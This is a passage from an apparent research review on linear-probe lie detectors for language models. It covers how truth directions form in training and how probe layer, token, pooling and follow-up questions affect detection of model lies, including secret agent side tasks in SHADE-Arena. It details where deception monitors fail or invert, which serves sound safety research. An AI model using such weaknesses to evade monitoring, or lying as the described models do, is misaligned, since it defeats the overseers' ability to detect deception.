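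2. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false texts. At about the same time, the models became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

The order makes sense, because a model can't detect that "Cairo" is wrong for France before it has learned that "Paris" is right. The delay may have been long because false texts were rare. By batch 7,500 the model had processed nearly a million texts, of which only about 10,000 were false. Raising the share of true texts to 99.9 per cent delayed the truth direction further but didn't prevent it.

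In the simpler model with uniform attention, a truth direction appeared even when every training text was true. The co-occurrence hypothesis can't explain this, because representing truth doesn't improve predictions when no training text is false. The mathematics of the training steps suggests that the truth signal is instead a by-product of removing information that interferes with predictions. Because the normalised vector has a fixed length, shrinking the rest of the vector strengthens the prediction of "Paris" at "France", so the model learns to subtract "France". When the model later has to predict "Lima" at "Peru", whatever remains of "France" interferes. "Paris" always follows "France" in true texts, so the model can use the contribution of "Paris" to cancel this remainder. When the model receives "France Cairo", the cancellation fails and the vector is longer than it would be for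 a true text.

This result did not hold when the model could also learn where to attend. Trained only on true texts, the model soon learned to attend to the current token, which is a simpler way to remove the clutter, and no truth direction formed. So some false texts seem necessary in this more realistic version, as the co-occurrence account predicts.

### Which token needs the signal

Knowing that "France Cairo" is false helps the model at "Peru", where it has to predict a capital, but not at "Cairo", where the next token is a random country. When attention is trainable, the truth signal is also much stronger at the second subject than at the first attribute. With 512 facts and vectors of 256 numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues report a final AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject and 0.57 at the first attribute. Probing only the last word of the claim would have found almost no signal, although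 the model does distinguish true claims from false ones.

Three-layer models learned a different method in four out of five training runs. The first attribute collected the information about its subject in the first layer, and the second subject then copied the resulting truth signal from it. In those runs, the last word of the claim did carry the signal. Patching suggested that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 uses a similar method.

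The invented language has no full stops, so the one-layer model can't explain why large models often represent whether a statement is true at the full stop. It does give a reason to expect the signal somewhere after the claim, either at a token where the model predicts the next fact or at one that passes the signal on to such a token. Because the model has only one layer, it gives no reason to expect the signal at any particular depth in large models, where sweeps find it growing over many layers.

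### Tests in trained language models

Ravfogel and colleagues next used English sentences from CounterFact, in pairs that were either both true or both false. They trained each small transformer on one kind of fact, such as where people work. These models had feed-forward blocks and two attention heads per layer, and they too memorised the facts before they separated true statements from false ones. By the end of training, the last layer separated them almost perfectly. Because each model learned only one kind of fact, the experiment doesn't show how a single direction could come to cover many kinds.

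The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on ordinary text, was given sentences to complete about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable when two false sentences came first than when two true ones did. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the co-occurrence hypothesis, but they would also fit any other mechanism that makes a model less sure of its facts in an unreliable text.

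Researchers tracked the signal through training using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B. Each test text consisted of four statements. The first three were either all true or all false, and the probe had to tell which. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its prediction across possible final words.

| Training step | Final word predicted correctly | Extra entropy after false statements | AUROC of the probe |
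|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The two phases overlap here. The probe improves most while the model is still learning facts, and after step 80,000 only the extra entropy clearly keeps growing. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. But many abilities improve over the same period, so the parallel rise is weak evidence that one causes the other.

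They also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal grew gradually over many layers. This counts against the one-layer model's mechanism, but not against the co-occurrence hypothesis. Large models have other ways to compare "France" with "Cairo", including feed-forward blocks, which the one-layer model lacks. Vicidomini found that these blocks can also work against the truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route among others.

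### Systematic errors and reliable sources

In the invented language, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject and the false ones are random, whereas real misconceptions are common and systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced. A model with no preference would give the correct solution 50 per cent.

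A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent for preferring the correct solution when the errors were random, but 48.8 per cent when they followed one consistent false rule. Another kind of single-rule error produced a small preference for the correct solution, at 55.6 per cent, so consistency isn't the whole explanation. Krestnikov measured only outputs, and a model without a preference might still represent the two kinds of solution differently. But if false statements form a consistent system, nothing in the text itself shows which system is true.

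A model might also learn to recognise reliable sources before it checks any claim. Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed this in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), before the co-occurrence hypothesis. They suggest that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to represent this shared "persona". In one test, they trained small transformers on equations from four invented sources, each named at the start of its equations. Probes could more easily predict whether the model's answer would be truthful when two of the sources were reliable on every type of equation than when each source was reliable on different types.

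Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers from TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 per cent, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no improvement. A general switch between truthful and untruthful sources would explain this, though part of the gain may come from simpler habits, such as answering "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA.

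The two accounts differ on where the signal can begin. A source's name or style can reveal a persona before the text has claimed anything, and a probe on Alpaca could partly predict from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. In the one-layer model, the signal can't form until both the subject and its attribute have appeared. At the full stop of a statement in ordinary text, a probe could be detecting either signal or both.

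## Detection tests: how probe placement changes accuracy

A lie detector has to give one score for a whole reply. Anyone who builds one from a probe must choose a layer and either a single token or a rule for combining several. Few studies change only one of these choices, because most new detectors also come with new training data. The few that do have found that moving a probe within the same model can lower a fairly good AUROC to far below 0.5.

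### A fifth of the way up or two thirds

In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues had six Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. They then trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was close to 50 per cent in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers, then declined slightly. Peak accuracy was about 80 per cent for the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and 90 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

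Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) used a much earlier layer, 20 per cent of the way up, in *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies that open-weight models tell in various situations. In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared this setting with a layer 66 per cent of the way up, which they chose because of the curve that Boxo and colleagues had found. They used a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The probes learned from honest replies and direct fabrications, and at test time they read the average hidden state of the whole reply. The tests covered four types of lie from the benchmark:

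- **False identity:** The model tries to convince the user of something untrue about itself, for example that it is human.
- **Secret:** The model has learned the user's gender in training and denies knowing it.
- **Wrong choice:** In a harmful context, the model picks an answer to a question about biological or computer security that contradicts what it otherwise believes.
- **Denied knowledge:** The model claims not to know how to do something hazardous.

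Moustafa and colleagues also estimated how well a linear probe could do with the right training data. They trained this "ceiling" probe on half of each set of lies and tested it on the other half, using activations from the end of a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. The table gives AUROCs at both depths.

| Type of lie | Logistic, 20% | Logistic, 66% | Difference-in-means, 20% | Difference-in-means, 66% | Ceiling, 20% | Ceiling, 66% |
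|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moving the logistic probe to a higher layer helped with false identities and secrets but reversed its ranking of wrong choices. Its average over the four types hides these effects, since it only fell from 0.49 to 0.46. The difference-in-means probe, by contrast, got worse on false identities.

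The deeper layer seems to hold at least as much information as the earlier one about lies told in harmful contexts, but a probe trained on fabrications tends to rank these lies in the wrong order relative to honest answers. For wrong choices, its AUROC of 0.31 at the deeper layer would become 0.69 if the probe's direction were reversed, which is higher than the 0.64 at the earlier layer. The ceiling also rises from 0.75 to 0.82, although that probe reads a different token. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose surface cues that help to detect these lies, but that explanation fits the numbers for wrong choices less well.

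For denied knowledge, the logistic probe is almost equally inverted at both depths. Kretschmar and colleagues had already found an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama 3.3 70B, so changing the layer is unlikely to fix the problem. The inversion was weaker in Gemma-2-27B, where Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe, 67 per cent of the way up the model, scored 0.35 for denied knowledge and 0.48 for wrong choices. They also trained that probe on omissions and exaggerations, so the difference may come from the training data as well as the model.

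The best training data also depends on the layer. At the 20 per cent layer of the Mistral model, fabrications were the best training examples for detecting wrong choices, but at the 66 per cent layer omissions were better. The experiment tested only two depths, so it can't show where either kind of training works best. Moustafa and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call a sharp decline in the last third of the model, but Boxo and colleagues describe the decline as slight, so a later layer might have done just as well.

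Even within one model, the best layer for a probe can depend on the behaviour being detected. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) measured the AUROC of a difference-in-means probe at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC first reached its maximum at layer 12 for instructed deception and at layer 19 for sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's false claim. The honest replies in the sycophancy test included cases where the model agreed with a user who was right, so the probe had to combine the model's agreement with the truth of the claim. Negated statements pose a similar problem, and there too the combined signal appears in later layers than its parts.

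### When validation data picks layer 4

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The researchers usually chose the earliest layer at which a probe reached its highest AUROC on validation data held out from its own training set. The table lists the layers they used in their main tests, numbered from 0, and relative depths that account for this numbering.

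| What the probe learned to tell apart | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 18 | 0.24 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 20 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus answers to questions with an order to answer wrongly | 20 | 0.26 |
| Honest and deceptive replies in role-play | 21 | 0.28 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 22 | 0.29 |
| "Yes" and "No" after "Did you lie?" | 31 | 0.40 |
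| "Yes" and "No" after "Are you a helpful AI?" | 32 | 0.41 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, using principal component analysis | 34 | 0.44 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 34 | 0.44 |
| "Yes" and "No" after "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.46 |

All ten layers are in the lower half of the model, well below the two-thirds mark. The two probes for instructions used nearly the same training data but are twelve layers apart, so the chosen layer also depends on the fitting and selection methods.

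For two of the ten probes, the researchers replaced the layer selected by the usual rule. The rule had selected layer 4 for the logistic probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and layer 5 for the self-description probe, which compares "Yes" and "No" after "Are you being deceptive?". Von Klinski and colleagues thought these layers suspiciously early, so they chose again using a set of role-play lies, which gave layers 22 and 36 respectively. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had designed both probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025).

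Validation probably favored early layers because the training data contain cues that a probe can detect after very little processing. The instruction probe learned from identical statements that followed a prompt describing the model as either honest or dishonest. A few layers of attention may be enough to carry information about that word to the statement's tokens, and new statements from the same set contain the same cue. For the self-description probe, "Yes" and "No" differ even before the first layer.

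To find out what the probes detect, von Klinski and colleagues used five tests:

- **Separate prompts:** The true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt, and the false one follows a prompt that gives the model a persona such as a flat-earther.
- **Shared prompt:** Both answers follow the persona's prompt.
- **Likelihood:** A game in the prompt rewards wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one.
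- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the model to disagree.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for a number in a particular kind of bracket. The wrong answer follows this format, and the right answer doesn't.

In the next table, an AUROC above 0.5 means that answers matching the model's usual belief tend to score as more truthful than answers contradicting it.

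| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Shared prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Likelihood | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Persona belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Compliance | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

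At the early layers, most values are close to 0.5. At the later layers, the probes respond much more strongly, but often to something other than truth. With separate prompts, the instruction probe improves from 0.645 to 0.862, but it could do this by recognising the persona prompt. A shared prompt removes this cue, and the probe scores 0.438. On the compliance test it falls to 0.170, which suggests that at layer 22 it largely detects whether an answer does what the prompt asks. The self-description probe shows the opposite pattern. It is nearly perfect on the compliance test, but its results on persona belief are completely inverted.

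A probe can score badly even at a good location, as two others in the study show. Both read layer 20 at the marker that ends the model's turn, and both were trained on true and false statements in a chat. On the compliance test, one scored 0.105 and the other 1.000. The better one was also trained on questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to answer wrongly. In those examples, the true answer always went against the instruction, so the probe could not use obedience as a sign of truth. Its success on the compliance test is partly a result of this design, but it also scored higher than the first probe with shared persona prompts, at 0.976 compared with 0.885. Layer 20 held a usable truth signal, but the simpler training data had led the first probe to a different direction.

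This may also help explain the inverted scores for denied knowledge in the Mistral model. A model that falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous is lying, but it is also being cautious, as its safety training encourages. A probe that partly detects whether a reply conforms to that training would rate the lie as more honest than the truth.

### Four ways to combine token scores

A linear probe can score every token in a reply, but a detector usually needs one number for the whole reply. Suppose someone asks a model about Australia and it replies "The capital is Sydney, a port." A probe gives each token a score, positive for a lie and negative for the truth. The scores here are invented. The last row gives weights a detector might have learned for the tokens.

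| | The | capital | is | Sydney | , | a | port | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie score | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Last-token reading uses only the score of the full stop. Averaging weights every token equally, and maximum pooling keeps only the highest score. Attention-weighted pooling multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the products. Miftakhova and Zaytsev applied similar weights to questions. The table shows each method's result for this reply and for one with eight more tokens that each score −1.

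| Method | Calculation for the short reply | Short reply | Longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Score of the full stop | −1 | −1 |
| Average | (7 − 6) / 8 | 0.13 | −0.44 |
| Maximum | Score of "Sydney" | 5 | 5 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.60 × 5 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.30 × 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

With a threshold of 0, last-token reading misses the lie in both replies. Averaging catches it in the short reply but not in the longer one, because the harmless tokens outweigh "Sydney". The weighted score is also lower in the longer reply, because the extra tokens take up some of the weight, but it stays well above the threshold.

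Maximum pooling isn't affected by this dilution but is more exposed to false alarms. If each token in an honest reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of a stray score above the threshold, the chance of at least one in n tokens is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 8 per cent for eight tokens and 63 per cent for a hundred. A detector that uses the highest token score therefore needs a higher threshold for longer replies, or a rule such as HaMI's, which averages several of the highest scores.

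For a linear probe with weights w, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state:

(w · h₁ + … + w · hₙ) / n = w · (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

The two can differ if the detector first converts each score to a probability. A probe trained on averaged states also learns different weights from one trained on separate tokens or on the last token.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared these ways of training in February 2026. Their statements covered definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They tuned the probe on Llama 3.3 70B by how well it transferred from one of these domains to the others:

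1. Train logistic regression probes on averaged tokens at every fifth layer, and keep the five best layers.
2. At those layers, compare logistic regression with a difference-in-means probe and linear discriminant analysis, a related method that takes the spread of the data into account. Train each on the last token, on averaged tokens and on all tokens separately.
3. Adjust the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights small.

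Logistic regression on averaged tokens at layer 33 did best. However, the first step had selected the layers where this combination worked well, and probes trained on the last token might have done best at another layer. The tests also always used averaged tokens, which may have given probes trained on averages an advantage.

For the other models, Ying and colleagues kept the averaged tokens and changed only the layer. The best layer was in the middle of every model and was the same for the base and chat versions of each model they tested. Performance declined more steeply in the later layers of the base models than in those of the chat models. The match between base and chat versions is less exact for the 70-billion-parameter model, where they tested only every fifth layer, than for the smaller Llama models, where they recorded every layer.

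Chat training seems to change the directions that represent truth more than the depth at which probes work best. The base and chat versions share a best layer, but probes trained on four of the domains detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model and only 0.62 in the chat model.

Bajwa and Poesio's results cast doubt on whether averaging across tokens is generally better than using the last token. Across two new sets of deceptive replies, logistic regression scored 0.722 with averaging and 0.571 with the last token, but difference-in-means probes reached 0.696 with the last token. On sycophantic replies about arithmetic, the last-token difference-in-means probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the two averaging probes scored lowest.

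The position of the evidence explains much of this. In the sycophancy data, replies share most of their wording and differ in the answer near the end, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." Averaging across tokens dilutes the answer with the shared words. For deception, the probes were trained on true statements cut off five words before the end, after a prompt calling the model honest or deceptive. The last token could be a mid-sentence word such as "as", with no special connection to a claim. The attention-weighted probe did well on sycophancy because it could learn which tokens to weight most. In one example, it put 38 per cent of the weight on the repeated false answer.

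Boxo and colleagues used only the final token when probing their arguments for wrong answers. Combining tokens lowered accuracy, even though the lie took up the whole reply.

Von Klinski and colleagues also compared two probes trained on the same statements about cities and Spanish words. The first read the last token of each bare statement at layer 18. The second read the marker after the statement in a chat at layer 20. With separate prompts, their AUROCs were 0.628 and 0.899. The format changed along with the token, so the gain can't be attributed to the token alone, but it shows the risk of applying a probe trained on plain text to a conversation.

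### Reading after a follow-up question

A detector can add a question after a reply and read the hidden state there, which avoids having to find the claim within the reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues asked "Was your last response deceptive?", wrote "No" as the model's answer and applied a probe to that answer. According to Moustafa and colleagues, this separated deceptive replies from control replies almost perfectly. However, the control replies had nothing to do with deception, which made them easier to tell apart from lies than honest replies in the same situation would be.

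Applying a probe to a follow-up question after the reply is attractive because the question's text is always the same and attention heads can gather information from anywhere in the reply. But a probe trained on ordinary statements may not work there. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change considerably once the prompt reaches a cue for an answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that earlier studies, including *Liars' Bench*, applied probes to follow-up questions without training them on such questions.

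Cooney and colleagues train their probe at the "Yes" or "No" that follows a question such as "did you lie in the last message?", a wording that worked better than the others they tried. They discard examples in which an honest model falsely confesses. They let reasoning models reason before answering but use only the hidden state at the answer.

Training a probe at the right token isn't enough if the training examples contain the wrong kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic probe at the end of the follow-up question, using the same general examples as for their other probes.

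| Type of lie | Follow-up probe, 20% | Follow-up probe, 66% |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Secret | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Wrong choice | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Seven of the eight values are more than 0.3 below the ceiling probe's, and the eighth is 0.28 below. The ceiling probe reads from the same place but was trained on different examples. The follow-up question therefore brings plenty of information about the lie to one token, but the direction learned from fabrications mostly fails to detect it.

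The probe from Cooney and colleagues had a similar weakness in the tests on Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 0.901 with separate prompts but 0.328 when both answers shared the persona's prompt, possibly because the model answers the follow-up question, "did you lie?", from the persona's point of view. If a flat-earther says that the Earth is round, the statement is true but contradicts what the flat-earther believes, so the model could judge it by that belief instead of by whether it is true. In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, this probe was almost perfect on the likelihood, persona belief and compliance tests but scored only 0.171 with shared prompts.

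The wording of the question affects probe accuracy more in small models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, monitored AI agents that had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each action, they added one of three questions. The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 in Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters.

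They also scored every question with both possible answers and subtracted one result from the other:

contrast score = score with the lying answer − score with the truthful answer

Suppose a long transcript adds 3 to the probe's score whichever answer follows. A detector that used only one answer might then raise a false alarm, but the 3 cancels in the contrast score. A cue that affects the two answers differently would still change the contrast score.

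### Probes that read several layers

Someone unsure which layer to probe can probe several. Hollinsworth and colleagues built four probes that read the same six layers, spread from 30 to 90 per cent of the way up the model. They trained the probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, far more than most earlier studies used.

| Probe | How it combines layers | Tokens it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages the results of six separate linear probes | Last token before the end-of-turn marker |
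| Small-network ensemble | Averages the results of six small neural networks | Last token before the end-of-turn marker |
| Covariance probe | Joins the six hidden states at each token and measures how their features vary together | All tokens in the final user and assistant turns |
| Axial probe | Uses attention across tokens and then across layers | All tokens in the final user and assistant turns |

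On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue side tasks, the four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other for most of the larger models. For Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, the small-network ensemble 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes 0.98.

All four probes read the same six layers, so the experiments don't measure how much using several layers improves on the best single layer. The difference between 0.89 and 0.94 comes from replacing linear probes with small networks. The covariance and axial probes also read many more tokens, which could account for much of their advantage. Vicidomini made the direct comparison in small models, where a classifier that used every layer did about as well as one that used the best single layer.

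Such a small difference is what one would expect if neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, and a misleading feature in the residual stream at layer 12 is likely to be there at layer 13 too. Suppose that the random part of a probe's score has variance s² at each of k layers, and that the correlation between any two layers is r. The variance of the average is then

s² · (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

Averaging probe scores across six layers removes only a sixth of the error variance if the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve and each layer alone has an AUROC of 0.90, the average reaches about 0.92. It would exceed 0.99 if the errors were independent.

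Combining layers can also lower accuracy. If the truth signal in this example were reversed at one of the six layers, it would cancel part of the signal from the others, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.83. The two ensembles guard against useless layers by leaving out any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more (guessing gives about 0.69). All six layers passed this test, but it uses training data, so it would miss a layer that works well on those examples and gets a new kind of lie backwards. The main benefit of an ensemble may be protection against choosing one very bad layer, rather than a higher score than the best layer.

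### Choosing a place in practice

The layer should be chosen on data unlike the training set. Held-out training data contains the same shortcuts as the rest, which is why layers 4 and 5 scored highest. Ying and colleagues' test of transfer between domains is stricter, as is the separate set of role-play lies, but neither guarantees that a probe will work on every kind of lie. At layer 33, probes from the five domains reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, although a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well. The data used to choose the layer should therefore resemble the lies the detector is meant to catch. The final score should come from separate data, because picking the best of many layers inflates its score on the data used to choose it.

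Researchers should also report the whole curve across layers. In the deception data that Bajwa and Poesio used, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Naming layer 12 as the best hides that it could not be distinguished from much later layers in those data. A second curve, for a different kind of lie, would show whether the probe's direction is still correct at each layer. When a model is told to lie, for example, the truth direction can reverse within a few layers, and comparing only two layers may miss where this happens.

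The right token to probe depends on where the claim is. For a single short statement, the full stop or the end of the turn is a sensible choice. If a reply answers a factual question and then continues, the exact answer tokens are better. When a long reply may contain a false claim anywhere, combining token scores with learned weights or using only a few of the highest scores is less likely to miss it than taking a plain average. An average makes more sense when the evidence is spread throughout the text. Bajwa and Poesio found this with probes for high-stakes situations. Methods that used every token scored 0.737 to 0.774, while last-token probes scored about 0.69. The training examples should use the same token and chat format that the detector will use in operation.

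A score well below 0.5 is a reason to investigate what the probe has detected. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already reversed the direction of their self-description probe because it worked better that way, but the five tests at layer 36 show why reversal isn't a general solution.

| Test | As used | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Shared prompt | 0.655 | 0.345 |
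| Likelihood | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Persona belief | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.956 | 0.044 |

The probe fails on at least two tests, even if its direction is reversed. It picks up a feature that correlates positively with truth in some situations and negatively in others, and only new training examples that separate that feature from truth can fix this.

An inverted probe can also look successful if researchers report only the share of lies it catches. At the deeper layer of the Mistral model, the logistic probe flagged 76 per cent of the wrong choices as lies, even though its AUROC was 0.31. Because every flagged lie scored higher than every unflagged honest answer, the AUROC must be at least 0.76 times the share of honest answers that weren't flagged. That share is therefore at most 0.31 / 0.76, or about 41 per cent, so the probe must have wrongly flagged at least 59 per cent of the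 honest answers.
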